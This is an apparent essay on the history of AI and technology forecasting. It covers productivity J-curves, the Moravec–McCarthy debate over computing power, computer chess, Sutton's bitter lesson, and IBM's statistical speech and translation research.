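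With this adjustment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that American total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, mainly because of software. These corrections to the level of productivity are large, but they explain little of the slowdown after 2004. The gap widened by only about 4% over those 13 years, or 0.3 percentage points a year, and official figures had evidently been understating growth before 2004 as well. Because the gap was still widening in 2017, the economy as a whole was still on the downward part of the J and had not reached the later phase, when hidden investments pay off and official figures overstate growth.

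They also did a rough calculation for AI. Annual growth in American output was 0.55 percentage points lower from 2010 to 2017 than from 2000 to 2007, which is worth about $107 billion a year. Companies' measurable investment in AI was $26–39 billion in 2016. To explain the whole shortfall in 2017, hidden investment would have had to be about three or four times the measured amount. They thought this was possible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when companies spent far less on AI. In a later version, they call the effect "small but growing."

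People can use the J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing productivity figure, because they can take a rise as a sign that the technology works and attribute a fall to company investment we can't see. The theory is only useful when someone measures that hidden investment separately, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to do, or says in advance when productivity should rise.

### Ding on leading sectors and the spread of technology

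Complementary investment also differs between countries, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this difference central to his explanation of national power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy gains a larger and more lasting advantage than one that dominates a few new, fast-growing industries and collects the profits before its rivals catch up. The common view he disputes is that countries rise by dominating these "leading sectors." Spreading a general-purpose technology takes decades, and it depends less on brilliant inventors than on a large supply of ordinary engineers and close links between the places that train them and the companies that employ them.

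The United States overtook Britain as the most productive large economy, although a strategist looking for leading sectors before 1914 would probably have picked Germany. German companies made nearly nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes, and other countries envied their research laboratories. Ding attributes the American lead to machine tools, the lathes, milling machines and grinders that cut metal into precise shapes.

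The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg explained in 1963 why machine tools mattered so much. Makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars all had to cut metal accurately, and they ran into many of the same problems. A machine-tool company that solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to the next. The machine-tool industry was always small, so anyone who ranked industries by sales would have overlooked it.

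Ding argues that the United States was better than Germany at training large numbers of mechanical engineers and at agreeing on standards, such as those for screw threads, that let different companies use the same parts and tools. German chemists were outstanding, but fewer industries could use their skills at the time. He also thinks that chemicals and electric power spread too late to explain a change in economic leadership before 1914. Devine's figures support him on electricity, which supplied only a quarter of factory power in 1909.

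The second comparison is between the United States and Japan after 1960. Japanese companies came to dominate consumer electronics, and by the mid-1980s they had overtaken American ones in memory chips. Many Americans thought Japan would become the leading economic power. Cohen and Zysman's book, part of this debate, warned that a country could use certain critical technologies to take the lead in what they called "strategic transformative industries." Japan caught up in several of these industries but did not overtake the United States in overall productivity. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because companies in many more of its industries learned to use computers, helped by universities that had set up computer science departments early and trained many software engineers.

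The two cases suggest that strategists watch the industries that make impressive products and miss the technologies that help industries across the economy. The evidence for this mistake is much stronger in the 1980s case, when worries about Japanese electronics filled books and government reports. In the nineteenth century, informed people noticed American machine tools quite early. A British government committee toured American factories in 1854, admired what it saw, and bought American machines for the Enfield rifle factory.

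Other factors might also explain how the United States and Japan fared. The United States before 1914 had a huge domestic market, plentiful natural resources and millions of immigrants. Japan's growth slowed after a property and stock market bubble burst around 1990, and its population was aging. Either country's path might have looked much the same with a different record on engineering education. Ding does compare his theory with rival explanations, including foreign threats and differences between types of capitalism. He also argues that American productivity growth fits his account better because it occurred across many industries and only after a long delay, while a leading-sector boom should be quick and narrow.

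The computing case is also hard to interpret because the United States led in both inventing and using computers. American companies created the microprocessor and most of the important software, and these were leading sectors by any reasonable definition. We therefore can't use the case to determine whether invention or widespread use mattered more. The comparison with Germany is more informative because the country with the best chemical research lost, though American companies were also excellent at inventing machine tools.

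Finally, Ding studies only three industrial revolutions, including Britain's, and the general-purpose technology in each is easier to identify once the outcome is known. To compensate for the small number of cases, he adds a statistical study of many countries, which tests whether better training in software engineering goes with wider use of computers. This is good support for the step in his argument from skills to adoption, but it doesn't test the next step, from adoption to national power. He also limits his claim to long-run economic growth, so his argument doesn't address the worry that a rival will use a lead in chips or AI for military purposes within a few years.

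### AI in 2026

AI in late 2026 looks a lot like Solow's computer age. About a quarter of American businesses use it, and more than 60% of computing and publishing companies do, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* in December. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years.

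In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give an explanation similar to David's. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will change more slowly, and that this will determine how soon AI's effects arrive. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. If they are right, companies will have to reorganize their open-ended work around a tool that is still unreliable at it.

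The current figures fit this view, but they also fit the view that AI is less useful than its supporters think. Suppose the 16% of employees who use AI every day started out about as productive as everyone else and became 10% more productive over two years, while nobody else gained anything. National output per hour would rise by 1.6%, or 0.8 percentage points a year. Productivity growth often moves by that much for unrelated reasons, so a technology could be very valuable to the people who use it and still be hard to find in the national figures.

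We can't tell from this history how long AI will take to raise productivity. Electricity took about 40 years from the first power stations, and computers took about 25 from the first microprocessor. AI could be faster because a company can subscribe to it without constructing a building, and because AI can do some of the reorganizing itself, such as writing the new software. But David pointed out in 1990 that information systems have a disadvantage that factories don't. When a steam plant wears out, its owner has to decide what to replace it with. A company's records and procedures never wear out in this way, so the company can keep using them long after it should have changed them.

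Weak national figures are therefore only weak evidence against AI, and they are not evidence for it. It would be more useful to compare companies that have redesigned their work around AI with similar companies that have only bought subscriptions. Crocker was collecting reports of this kind from electric factories in 1901, about twenty years before the surge in national productivity. If the redesigned companies were no more productive after several years, skeptics would have a much better argument than they can make from the national figures.

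## Computer chess and the dispute over raw processing power

AI researchers disagreed about the value of compute long before companies began buying AI. In May 1976 Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford, wrote an essay arguing that the field's computers were about a million times too weak. His adviser John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence," replied that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. Both men put specific claims in writing, so we can compare them with what happened later, and chess provided the first good test.

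### Moravec's estimate and McCarthy's reply

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec estimated the shortage of computing power in two ways, the first based on vision. He assumed that each thin layer of cells in the visual system applies one simple operation, such as finding edges, to the whole image. The visual cortex is thick enough for about 1,000 such layers, and the eye handles about ten images a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second, each on an image of a million points. The PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to do one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. Moravec reduced this factor to 100,000 because a program could skip parts of the picture.

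His other estimate covered the whole brain. If 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, the brain can process up to 40 trillion bits a second. He put the upper limit for a PDP-10 at 27 million bits a second, again roughly a million times less.

Moravec compared AI to the early history of flight. An inventor with a weak engine has to design a nearly perfect wing before leaving the ground, but a strong engine will lift almost any shape, which the inventor can then improve by flying it. He thought AI researchers were wasting years on efficient programs when faster computers would have let them try out crude ones. He blamed his colleagues' silence about the shortage of computing power on wishful thinking, fear of losing funding, and "scientific snobbery" toward engineering.

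McCarthy answered in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence, even with a thousand times more computing power than Moravec wanted. He called Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false." But he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in computing power.

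McCarthy's best argument used Moravec's own arithmetic. A computer too slow for real-time vision can still process a single picture if given enough time. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could apply all 1,000 operations to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and a newer model could do it in nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If he knew a brute-force solution to vision, he should have been able to demonstrate it on one picture.

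This argument is good for a finished program but weaker for one still in development. A researcher who waits two days for each result can't test many ideas, which was Moravec's main complaint. The argument is weaker still for programs that learn from examples. At two days per picture, one pass through a million pictures would take about 5,000 years.

McCarthy didn't change his mind. Decades later he wrote in *Basic Questions* that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that this was the orthodox view in the 1970s and that McCarthy joked that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins." Moravec is hardly a neutral witness to his colleagues' beliefs, but McCarthy's own comments support Moravec's account of McCarthy's view.

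Moravec made a large error in the opposite direction. He was right that computing would become vastly cheaper, but he expected this too soon. In 1976 he predicted that within ten years a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million small computers, or about a trillion operations a second. In 2004 he reported that Virginia Tech had built a machine capable of 10 trillion for about $6 million, a record low cost, so his forecast came true roughly 18 years late. By then he had also raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain to 100 trillion operations a second.

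### What Belle gained from looking further ahead

Chess was a convenient test because the results are easy to check. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet McCarthy and others that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. According to the lecture *Chess and Informatics*, Levy won the bet but lost one game, the first that a computer ever won against a master.

A chess program looks ahead by trying each legal move, each possible reply, and so on. A ply is one move by one player. The program scores the positions it reaches, for example by counting the pieces, and works backward to find the best first move. Programmers could improve its play by adding chess knowledge to help it score positions better or ignore moves no master would consider. They could also build a faster machine to look further ahead. That seemed expensive, because each extra ply required about 5.5 times as much computation,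 even in an efficient program.

Ken Thompson of Bell Labs designed his chess machine, Belle, for speed. Its circuits were laid out like a chessboard and could find all the legal moves in a position almost instantly. To measure the value of searching deeper, Thompson had Belle play against versions of itself that searched to different depths. Both sides had the same chess knowledge, so any difference in results came from search depth.

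Heinz (2000) collected the results in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*. Each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points in Thompson's 1982 experiment, which covered depths from 3 to 8 plies, and 217 in his 1983 experiment with Joe Condon, which covered 4 to 9 plies. A player with a 200-point advantage should score about 76% against a weaker opponent. At 5.5 times the work per ply, these gains come to roughly 90 to 100 points for each doubling of speed.

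Each doubling of computing adds about the same number of rating points, but the tenth doubling requires 512 times as much additional computing as the first. Because the price of computing was falling exponentially, a programmer who kept the same budget and the same program could still expect to gain rating points at a steady pace. Someone who looked only at how much computing the next ply required would have missed this steady improvement.

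Thompson's results are imprecise because each match had only 20 games. If one version scores 15 out of 20, Heinz's formula gives a 95% range of about 56% to 94%, which corresponds to an advantage of 40 to 480 rating points. Other teams later found gains of 195 to 232 points per ply with their own programs, so deeper search almost certainly helped a lot. The early experiments were too small to show whether the gains were shrinking.

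Heinz showed that the returns to deeper search diminished, even when measured per ply, for one strong commercial program, Fritz 6. In 17,150 games at depths from 5 to 12 plies, the version that searched one ply deeper won less often and drew more often as the depth increased.

A 1990 experiment compared search with knowledge more directly. Hans Berliner's team tested their machine Hitech against Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge. Each extra ply of search added 232 rating points for Lotech and 195 for Hitech. Deeper search may have let Lotech find by calculation some of what was programmed into Hitech, but each match had only 16 games, so the difference could easily be chance.

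### Deep Blue

One of Feng-hsiung Hsu's original goals in designing chess machines was to see what would happen if he made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes the result, Deep Blue, a computer with 480 custom chess chips. In May 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match with two wins, one loss and three draws.

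Thompson's results can be used to estimate roughly how much that speed should have helped. A thousandfold increase lets a program search about four plies deeper, which at 217 points per ply would add nearly 870 points. Belle was rated as a master, a level that starts at 2200, so a straight extrapolation gives a rating of about 3070. Kasparov's rating had recently passed 2800, and Deep Blue only just beat him. Six games are too few to establish a rating, but the narrow result fits Heinz's finding that the gains shrink at greater depths.

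Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and looked an average of 14 plies ahead. Moravec calculated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that an ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so matching Deep Blue at chess would take about 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). On any other task, Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 1,000 MIPS.

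Deep Blue also contained a great deal of human chess knowledge. Its builders gave it a large database of openings and endgames, and they consulted grandmasters when they tuned the functions that scored positions and selected lines for deeper search. The win shows that a program could beat a grandmaster without thinking like one. But IBM did not test Deep Blue against Kasparov without this human knowledge, so the win doesn't show that speed alone could have been enough.

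In 2003 Deep Junior drew a match with Kasparov on a computer capable of roughly 15 billion instructions a second, about a two-hundredth of Moravec's figure for Deep Blue. This supports part of McCarthy's position, since a better program could play world-class chess on much weaker hardware. It also supports Moravec, who had predicted from the history of flight that more efficient programs would come after brute-force ones.

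### Thirty years at one million instructions a second

Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Moravec argued that most other AI researchers, by contrast, spent 30 years with almost no increase in computing power. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS.

AI laboratories used advances in computing to get cheaper machines rather than faster ones. In the 1970s they shared PDP-10s that cost about a million dollars and delivered just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought $100,000 Vax computers with about the same power, and a few years later individual researchers had $10,000 workstations that were no faster. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer could do as much. Funding had fallen while the number of machines grew, and Moravec wrote in *The big freeze* (1998)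 that this "dilution" absorbed the gains. The computing power available to each program then began to double every year, and reached 500 MIPS by 1998.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that if progress depended on the power of each researcher's computer, the field could have advanced faster by firing most of its researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. He asked whether Moravec would endorse that.

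Moravec replied that confiscating the equipment of 99% of AI sites would have given the remaining 1% a hundredfold increase in computing power, or about a seven-year advantage. But he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that even then, the remaining 1% of researchers would have had more computing power than before, so by Moravec's logic progress should still have sped up. Moravec then admitted that other bottlenecks would matter in extreme cases. He imagined 1,000 researchers who would succeed in year 20, when ordinary workstations became powerful enough. Ten researchers with supercomputers would have enough power by year 14. But because discoveries depend partly on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets," he doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in time.

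Spreading cheap computers among many researchers was therefore not obviously a mistake, because it let more people work on AI and produced more ideas. AI researchers also could not easily have chosen otherwise. Moravec attributed the shortage of computing power mainly to lack of money, and only in small part to disbelief that the power was needed. He said that even the few millions AI spent on computers over several decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer.

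Extra hardware was also hard to use. During a 1992 sabbatical, Moravec tried to run his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine, compared with 20 from the computer on his desk.

Hanson also objected that Moravec had chosen favorable examples. AI abilities had kept pace with hardware in chess, image analysis and speech recognition, but many researchers had avoided those problems because they seemed to need so much computing. They worked instead on problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no reason to expect faster hardware to help there. Moravec replied that human intuition requires both enormous processing and enormous stored knowledge, but did not explain how a machine would get the knowledge. Developers of language models eventually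 found a way to use compute to extract knowledge from text, so more compute and data can now partly overcome a shortage of knowledge.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, generalized from this history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). His premise is that the cost of computing keeps falling exponentially. He says most researchers work as if the compute available to them were constant, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program. But far more compute becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes, and methods that can use it then overtake those that rely on human knowledge. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep using more compute indefinitely.

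The argument also depends on a tradeoff between building in knowledge and using more compute. Sutton accepts that the two need not conflict, but says they usually do in practice. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, they become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale up.

Suppose a team spends three years writing chess rules that help as much as a fourfold increase in speed. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a rival who changes nothing also gains a factor of four. If the rules still help on the new computers, the team's total gain is equivalent to a sixteenfold increase in speed, and the work was worthwhile. If the rules prevent the program from searching deeper, the rival will soon be ahead. Sutton's conclusion depends on the second outcome being typical. IBM's Deep Blue won with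 a combination of expert knowledge and massive search.

AlphaZero is a much better example for Sutton. Google DeepMind's program learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human openings or strategy, and surpassed earlier programs that relied on expert knowledge. According to Sutton, the losing side in chess complained that brute force was not a general strategy. That was a fair description of Deep Blue, whose chips could only play chess, but AlphaZero's learning method worked for several games.

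Moravec's history is a problem for the claim about constant compute, because the power available to a typical AI program did stay constant from 1960 to 1990. Researchers who planned on 1 MIPS in that period were right about the computing power they would have, and a student who designed a program for a computer a thousand times faster would have had nothing to run it on. Their assumption became a serious mistake only after 1990. Sutton also names no researchers and quotes no forecasts, so his essay by itself is weak evidence about what people expected.

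The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argued that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. The successful image-recognition programs of the time were convolutional networks, which people had designed to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. Learning to do this from scratch would have required vastly more computing. People also choose the network's structure, plan its training and label the examples. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to leave out this work and say the machine had learned by itself.

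He is right about the work, and the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured from the Transformer design are good evidence for him. But Sutton had already acknowledged that modern vision systems use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances." The two men disagree partly about what counts as human knowledge. Sutton's argument is much more convincing against rules about a single object, such as the shape of a stop sign, than against rules that apply to nearly every picture, such as that an object can appear anywhere in it. However, he gives no clear test for telling the two kinds of rule apart.

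Brooks also doubted that the growth in compute could last. He reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty, and he thought the cost of training would exclude everyone except very large companies. Training did become that expensive, but he was wrong to think this would stop progress. Language models' training compute has grown fivefold a year, faster than the yearly doubling of computer performance Moravec saw in the late 1990s. Falling prices can't explain growth that fast, so much of it must have come from larger budgets. A February 2026 essay on Econlib suggests that people may have underestimated AI partly because they underestimated how much money investors would provide. Sutton's essay also left out larger budgets and attributed the growth of compute to falling costs.

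Too little compute can also make a good idea look bad. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, describes rereading old papers that had the right approach but lacked the data and compute to make it work, and calls the lesson "bitter for both sides." Researchers who test a promising method on too small a computer may conclude that they need a better theory, as McCarthy did. Gwern also recalls searches for better network designs that used a lot of compute and achieved less than enlarging a standard model, so the value of compute also depended on how people used it.

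### Language models and human knowledge

Many people have cited Sutton's essay to justify building ever larger language models, but Sutton isn't sure these models are an example of his bitter lesson. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, he called them "clearly a way of using massive computation" and also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, since they learn from text people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He said that would be another instance of the bitter lesson, because an approach that relies on human knowledge would again have been surpassed.

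Sutton's lesson doesn't help anyone predict whether language models will keep improving or another method will replace them, because people can credit the compute that trained them in the first case and blame the human text in their training data in the second. To make the lesson testable, Sutton would have to say in advance how much human knowledge is too much, or what language models will fail to do.

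The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that starting with human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice, though he admitted he was speculating about why. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argued that learning by imitation and learning from experience complement each other. Developers have since had considerable success training models on human text and then using reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, which so far is a large exception to the pattern Sutton described. Sutton also told Patel that the bitter lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and might not apply to the next 70.

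### What AI results by late 2026 settle

Moravec recalled that researchers who worked on abstract reasoning were especially likely to believe AI didn't need more power, so mathematics is a good place to judge the dispute. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse," published on LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The models behind those results use vastly more compute than anyone had in 1976.

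Moravec was right about how to get to powerful AI in practice. At a million operations a second, a PDP-10 would need nearly four million years to train even a small language model with a billion parameters. Running the finished model would take about half an hour per token, and the computer's main memory of about 9 million bits couldn't have held the parameters. McCarthy was also right to concede that the shortest path might include a million-fold increase in processing power, and if anything he was too cautious.

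McCarthy was also right that processing power alone would not be enough. Language models depend on ideas that nobody had in 1976, including the Transformer, and there is no good reason to think that the programs of the time would have become intelligent on faster computers. Moravec never expected the old programs to be enough either. He wanted faster computers so that people could experiment and find better programs, which is roughly what happened. It is hard to say how much the hardware contributed, because researchers could test many of the new ideas only after they had it.

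Moravec's estimate of the brain's power also remains uncertain. He got his 1998 figure of 100 million MIPS by scaling up an estimate for the retina. In the same discussion, Anders Sandberg counted signals between groups of neurons and got 10 billion MIPS. Language models don't show which figure is closer, because they aren't copies of the brain and their abilities don't match a person's task by task.

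Nobody has refuted McCarthy's boldest claim, that some program could have reached human-level intelligence on the computers of 1976. The large models of 2026 show only that one approach needs far more computing power. Deep Junior shows how much computing power better programs can save, but most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues found in language models grow with scale, so they would be much smaller on a machine like the PDP-10. Nobody has found McCarthy's program in fifty years, which is some evidence that it doesn't exist, though the evidence would be stronger if researchers had kept looking after they got faster computers.

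## Speech, translation and images: the value of data

Moravec and McCarthy argued about processing power and programming, and paid much less attention to data. In the same years, a group at IBM found that a computer could get much of the information it needed about English by counting words in a large collection of text. Linguists and AI researchers took about twenty years to accept this, and computer vision researchers went through a similar change even later.

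### IBM's speech group

IBM started its research on speech because it feared running out of demand for computers. Frederick Jelinek recalled in his 2009 speech *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that the company worried computers would soon be powerful enough for everything customers wanted. Someone suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing, and in 1971 a task force recommended setting up a research group. Like Douglas Hartree twenty years earlier, IBM estimated demand from the uses it already knew.

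Jelinek took over the group in 1972. He came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over imperfect lines, and he treated speech recognition as a problem of that kind. The speaker has some words in mind, the voice and the microphone garble them, and the computer has to work out what the words were. Most of the teams in a rival government program wrote rules by hand or compared the sound with stored templates. IBM's recognizer instead looked for the string of words W that maximizes

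P(sound | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying W would produce this sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say W at all. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of W given the sound as the product of these factors divided by P(sound). The divisor is the same for every candidate, so the recognizer can leave it out.

Suppose a mumbled recording fits "ride a letter" slightly better than "write a letter," by 5 to 4, but people say "write a letter" 1,000 times as often. Combining these ratios favors "write" by 800 to 1, so the computer gets the sentence right without any information about what a letter is.

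IBM estimated the first factor from recordings of people reading known sentences. The second was easy at first because the group generated sentences from its own artificial grammar, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol," and so knew every probability exactly. Around 1978 the group moved on to real sentences from IBM's correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Stan Petrick, a linguist on loan to the group, had told his colleagues not to worry because he would "just make a little grammar," but he never did.

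They counted three-word sequences, or trigrams, instead. If "write a" appears 200 times in a collection of text and "write a letter" appears 30 times, the estimated chance that "letter" comes next is 30/200, or 15%. Multiplying these estimates for each word in a sentence gives P(W), the estimated probability of the whole sentence.

This method needs a lot of text. With 5,000 words there are 5,000³, or 125 billion, possible trigrams, and a text of 100 million words can contain fewer than one in a thousand of them. Most of the missing ones are nonsense, but some are ordinary phrases. A recognizer that gives such a phrase a probability of zero will always get it wrong. The group therefore blended the trigram estimate with estimates from pairs of words and from single words, which are cruder but rarely zero. More text improves P(W) because the recognizer can rely more on trigram counts and less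 on the cruder estimates.

The resulting system, Tangora, ran in nearly real time by 1984, though speakers had to pause between words and the group had to train it separately for each person. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science sums up the group's approach in the slogan "There's no data like more data."

Even so, Jelinek says IBM's researchers were "sure" that a grammatical approach would beat trigrams. In 1987 they paid the University of Lancaster to mark up the grammar of a large number of English sentences, and asked for quantity even if quality suffered somewhat. But adding the parts of speech of the preceding words didn't improve the predictions. Some more elaborate statistical models did help, but Jelinek thought the gain wasn't worth the complication once the internet supplied enormous amounts of text.

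In 1987 the group applied the same formula to translation, though nobody in it spoke French when they started. A French sentence took the place of the sound, and the computer looked for the English sentence that maximized P(French | English) × P(English). Canada's Parliament publishes its proceedings in both languages, which gave IBM a huge set of matched sentences.

### Why linguists and engineers objected

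In 1988, the group submitted its first translation results to Coling, a leading conference on computational linguistics. An anonymous reviewer rejected the paper on the grounds that everyone had recognized the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950, and added that "the crude force of computers is not science."

Much of this confidence went back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Liberman's 2010 obituary *Fred Jelinek* describes the argument Chomsky made in 1957 with the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order. Presumably neither had ever occurred in English, so Chomsky said that any statistical model would have to treat them as equally remote from English, although only the first is grammatical. The argument works against a program that gives every unseen sequence the same probability, but not against one that estimates the probability of a new sequence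 from similar ones. Liberman notes that later research showed the general claim to be false, but by then it had helped turn a generation of researchers against statistical methods. When Liberman suggested in the late 1970s that Kenneth Church, then a student at MIT, add probabilities to his grammar rules, Church quoted one of his professors: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake."

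The engineer John Pierce had more direct influence over funding. He was a senior research executive at Bell Labs and had supervised the team that developed the transistor. In 1966 he chaired a committee whose report persuaded the American government to stop paying for machine translation. Three years later he attacked speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He wrote that people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers," attracted money through glamour and deceit, and built elaborate systems that taught nobody anything. He also thought no machine could type whatever anyone said without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. According to Liberman, most American researchers outside IBM then either left the field or spent about a decade on very limited problems, such as recognizing single words from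 a small list.

Pierce was right that a team learns little about why its system works by demonstrating it on its own examples. Jelinek's group dealt with this by testing competing methods on the same recordings and scoring them automatically. From 1986 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, made the teams it funded do the same. Liberman credits this practice with letting many small improvements add up over decades, so that by 2010 speech recognition and translation were good enough for many uses.

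Pierce was less successful as a forecaster. The systems of 2010 were useful without anything like a native speaker's understanding, so he had overstated how much of it a useful machine would need. But he meant a machine that could handle any speech, and Jelinek himself still called speech recognition unsolved in 2009. Pierce's larger mistake was to assume that scientists had to explain how language works before engineers could make much progress. He underrated how much a machine could learn from text.

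That mistake was easier to make in 1969 than it looks now, because very little machine-readable text existed. A collection of one million words still counted as large in the early 1980s. The reviewer of 1988 had less excuse, because he or she could have looked at IBM's results with speech. Some experts missed the point without being hostile. Bob Moore, a language researcher, first heard Jelinek describe the method in 1984. In *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, a collection of colleagues' memories (Chelba, 2010), he says he was so used to formal grammars that he felt sure the method could not be useful. About five years later he began to change his mind, and he eventually used statistical methods in his own research.

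### The critics' best case

The computer scientist Yorick Wilks made a much better argument than the Coling reviewer because he looked at what IBM's translation system could do. In *Corpora and Machine Translation* (1993), he admitted that it had done better than many skeptics expected. But with pure statistics, it had reached a limit of translating about 40% of sentences acceptably. IBM had then started to add linguistic information, including tables of word forms and ways to distinguish a word's different senses. Wilks compared this to stone soup, the folk tale in which a traveler claims to make soup from a stone and persuades the villagers to contribute all the real ingredients.

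In tests that DARPA supervised, IBM's system did significantly worse than SYSTRAN, a commercial system whose makers had built it up by laboriously correcting errors. IBM had taken about four years to reach a level that SYSTRAN had reached in three or four. Wilks expected IBM to reply that it could add the next language much faster, but doing so required millions of matched sentences, and few pairs of languages had a source comparable to the Canadian proceedings.

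Wilks also thought no serious statistical method could handle the sentence "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall." To translate "several" into a language that marks gender, the translator has to know that people who are shot at tend to fall. A count of three-word sequences can't supply that knowledge. Wilks said he couldn't really imagine a purely statistical program summarizing a text or answering questions.

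Language models now do all of these things. They learn by predicting the next token, the task IBM gave its trigram model, and nobody writes grammar rules for them. Wilks conceded that statistics could cover any feature of language given enough text, but he thought the computing and data required would never be practical. He called three words "the realistic computational limit," at a time when IBM's system needed an hour of computation to translate a ten-word sentence. He was right about trigrams and about 1993, but he was wrong to treat that year's computers as a permanent limit. Sutton criticizes this assumption of constant compute, and speech recognition is one of his examples.

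By 2011 the statistical approach was so dominant that Kenneth Church, one of its leaders, thought it had gone too far. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) argued that his generation had picked the "low hanging fruit," the facts about language that show up in short sequences of words. A trigram model can't reliably choose between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet in the hall," because "keys" is too far back. Church admitted that attempts to handle such cases had usually broken more sentences than they fixed. But he expected that the easy gains would run out and that younger researchers would have to take Chomsky and Pierce more seriously, and he suggested that a return to theory might be due in the 2010s.

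Church was right that short sequences would not be enough. But the solution came from neural networks that could learn from much longer passages, with far more data and compute, and linguistic theory contributed very little. His paper shows how a forecaster can correctly identify a method's limits and still misjudge what will replace it.

### A thousand times more text

Even researchers who had accepted statistical approaches kept comparing clever methods on small collections of text. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft wanted to improve a grammar checker. Before inventing a new method, they tested how much the existing ones would improve with much more data.

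Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, blanked out words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than," and had programs choose the right one from the surrounding words. Any well-edited text already contains the correct answers, so no one had to label examples by hand. Earlier studies had trained on a million words or less. Banko and Brill used up to a billion, drawn from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, and tested the programs on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*.

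Accuracy kept rising all the way to a billion words, by about the same amount for each tenfold increase. Their results for two pairs of words were:

| Training text | "then" or "than" | "among" or "between" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| 1 billion words | 98.8% | 90.2% |

The extra text removed about two-thirds of the errors on the first pair and nearly half on the second. Spread evenly over the range, each tenfold increase in data cut errors by roughly 31% on the first pair and 19% on the second, a slow but steady improvement like the returns in a scaling law.

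The ranking of the methods also changed with more data. *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper by Banko and Brill, compared five methods. The simplest, which looked only at the words immediately before and after the gap, was among the best with a million words and the worst with a billion. The method that was worst with a million words improved a great deal with more data. The worst method with about 20 million words beat the best with one million, so a researcher could gain more by collecting text than by choosing the best method.

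Researchers had missed this partly because they looked at the gain from each additional word, which does shrink, while the supply of text was growing by multiples. When Banko and Brill plotted accuracy from 100,000 to a million words, the curve seemed to flatten, and a reader could easily have concluded that more text would bring only minor gains. By some estimates, the web already held more than 500 billion words, yet the average training set in papers at a workshop devoted to "very large corpora" had barely grown between 1995 and 2000.

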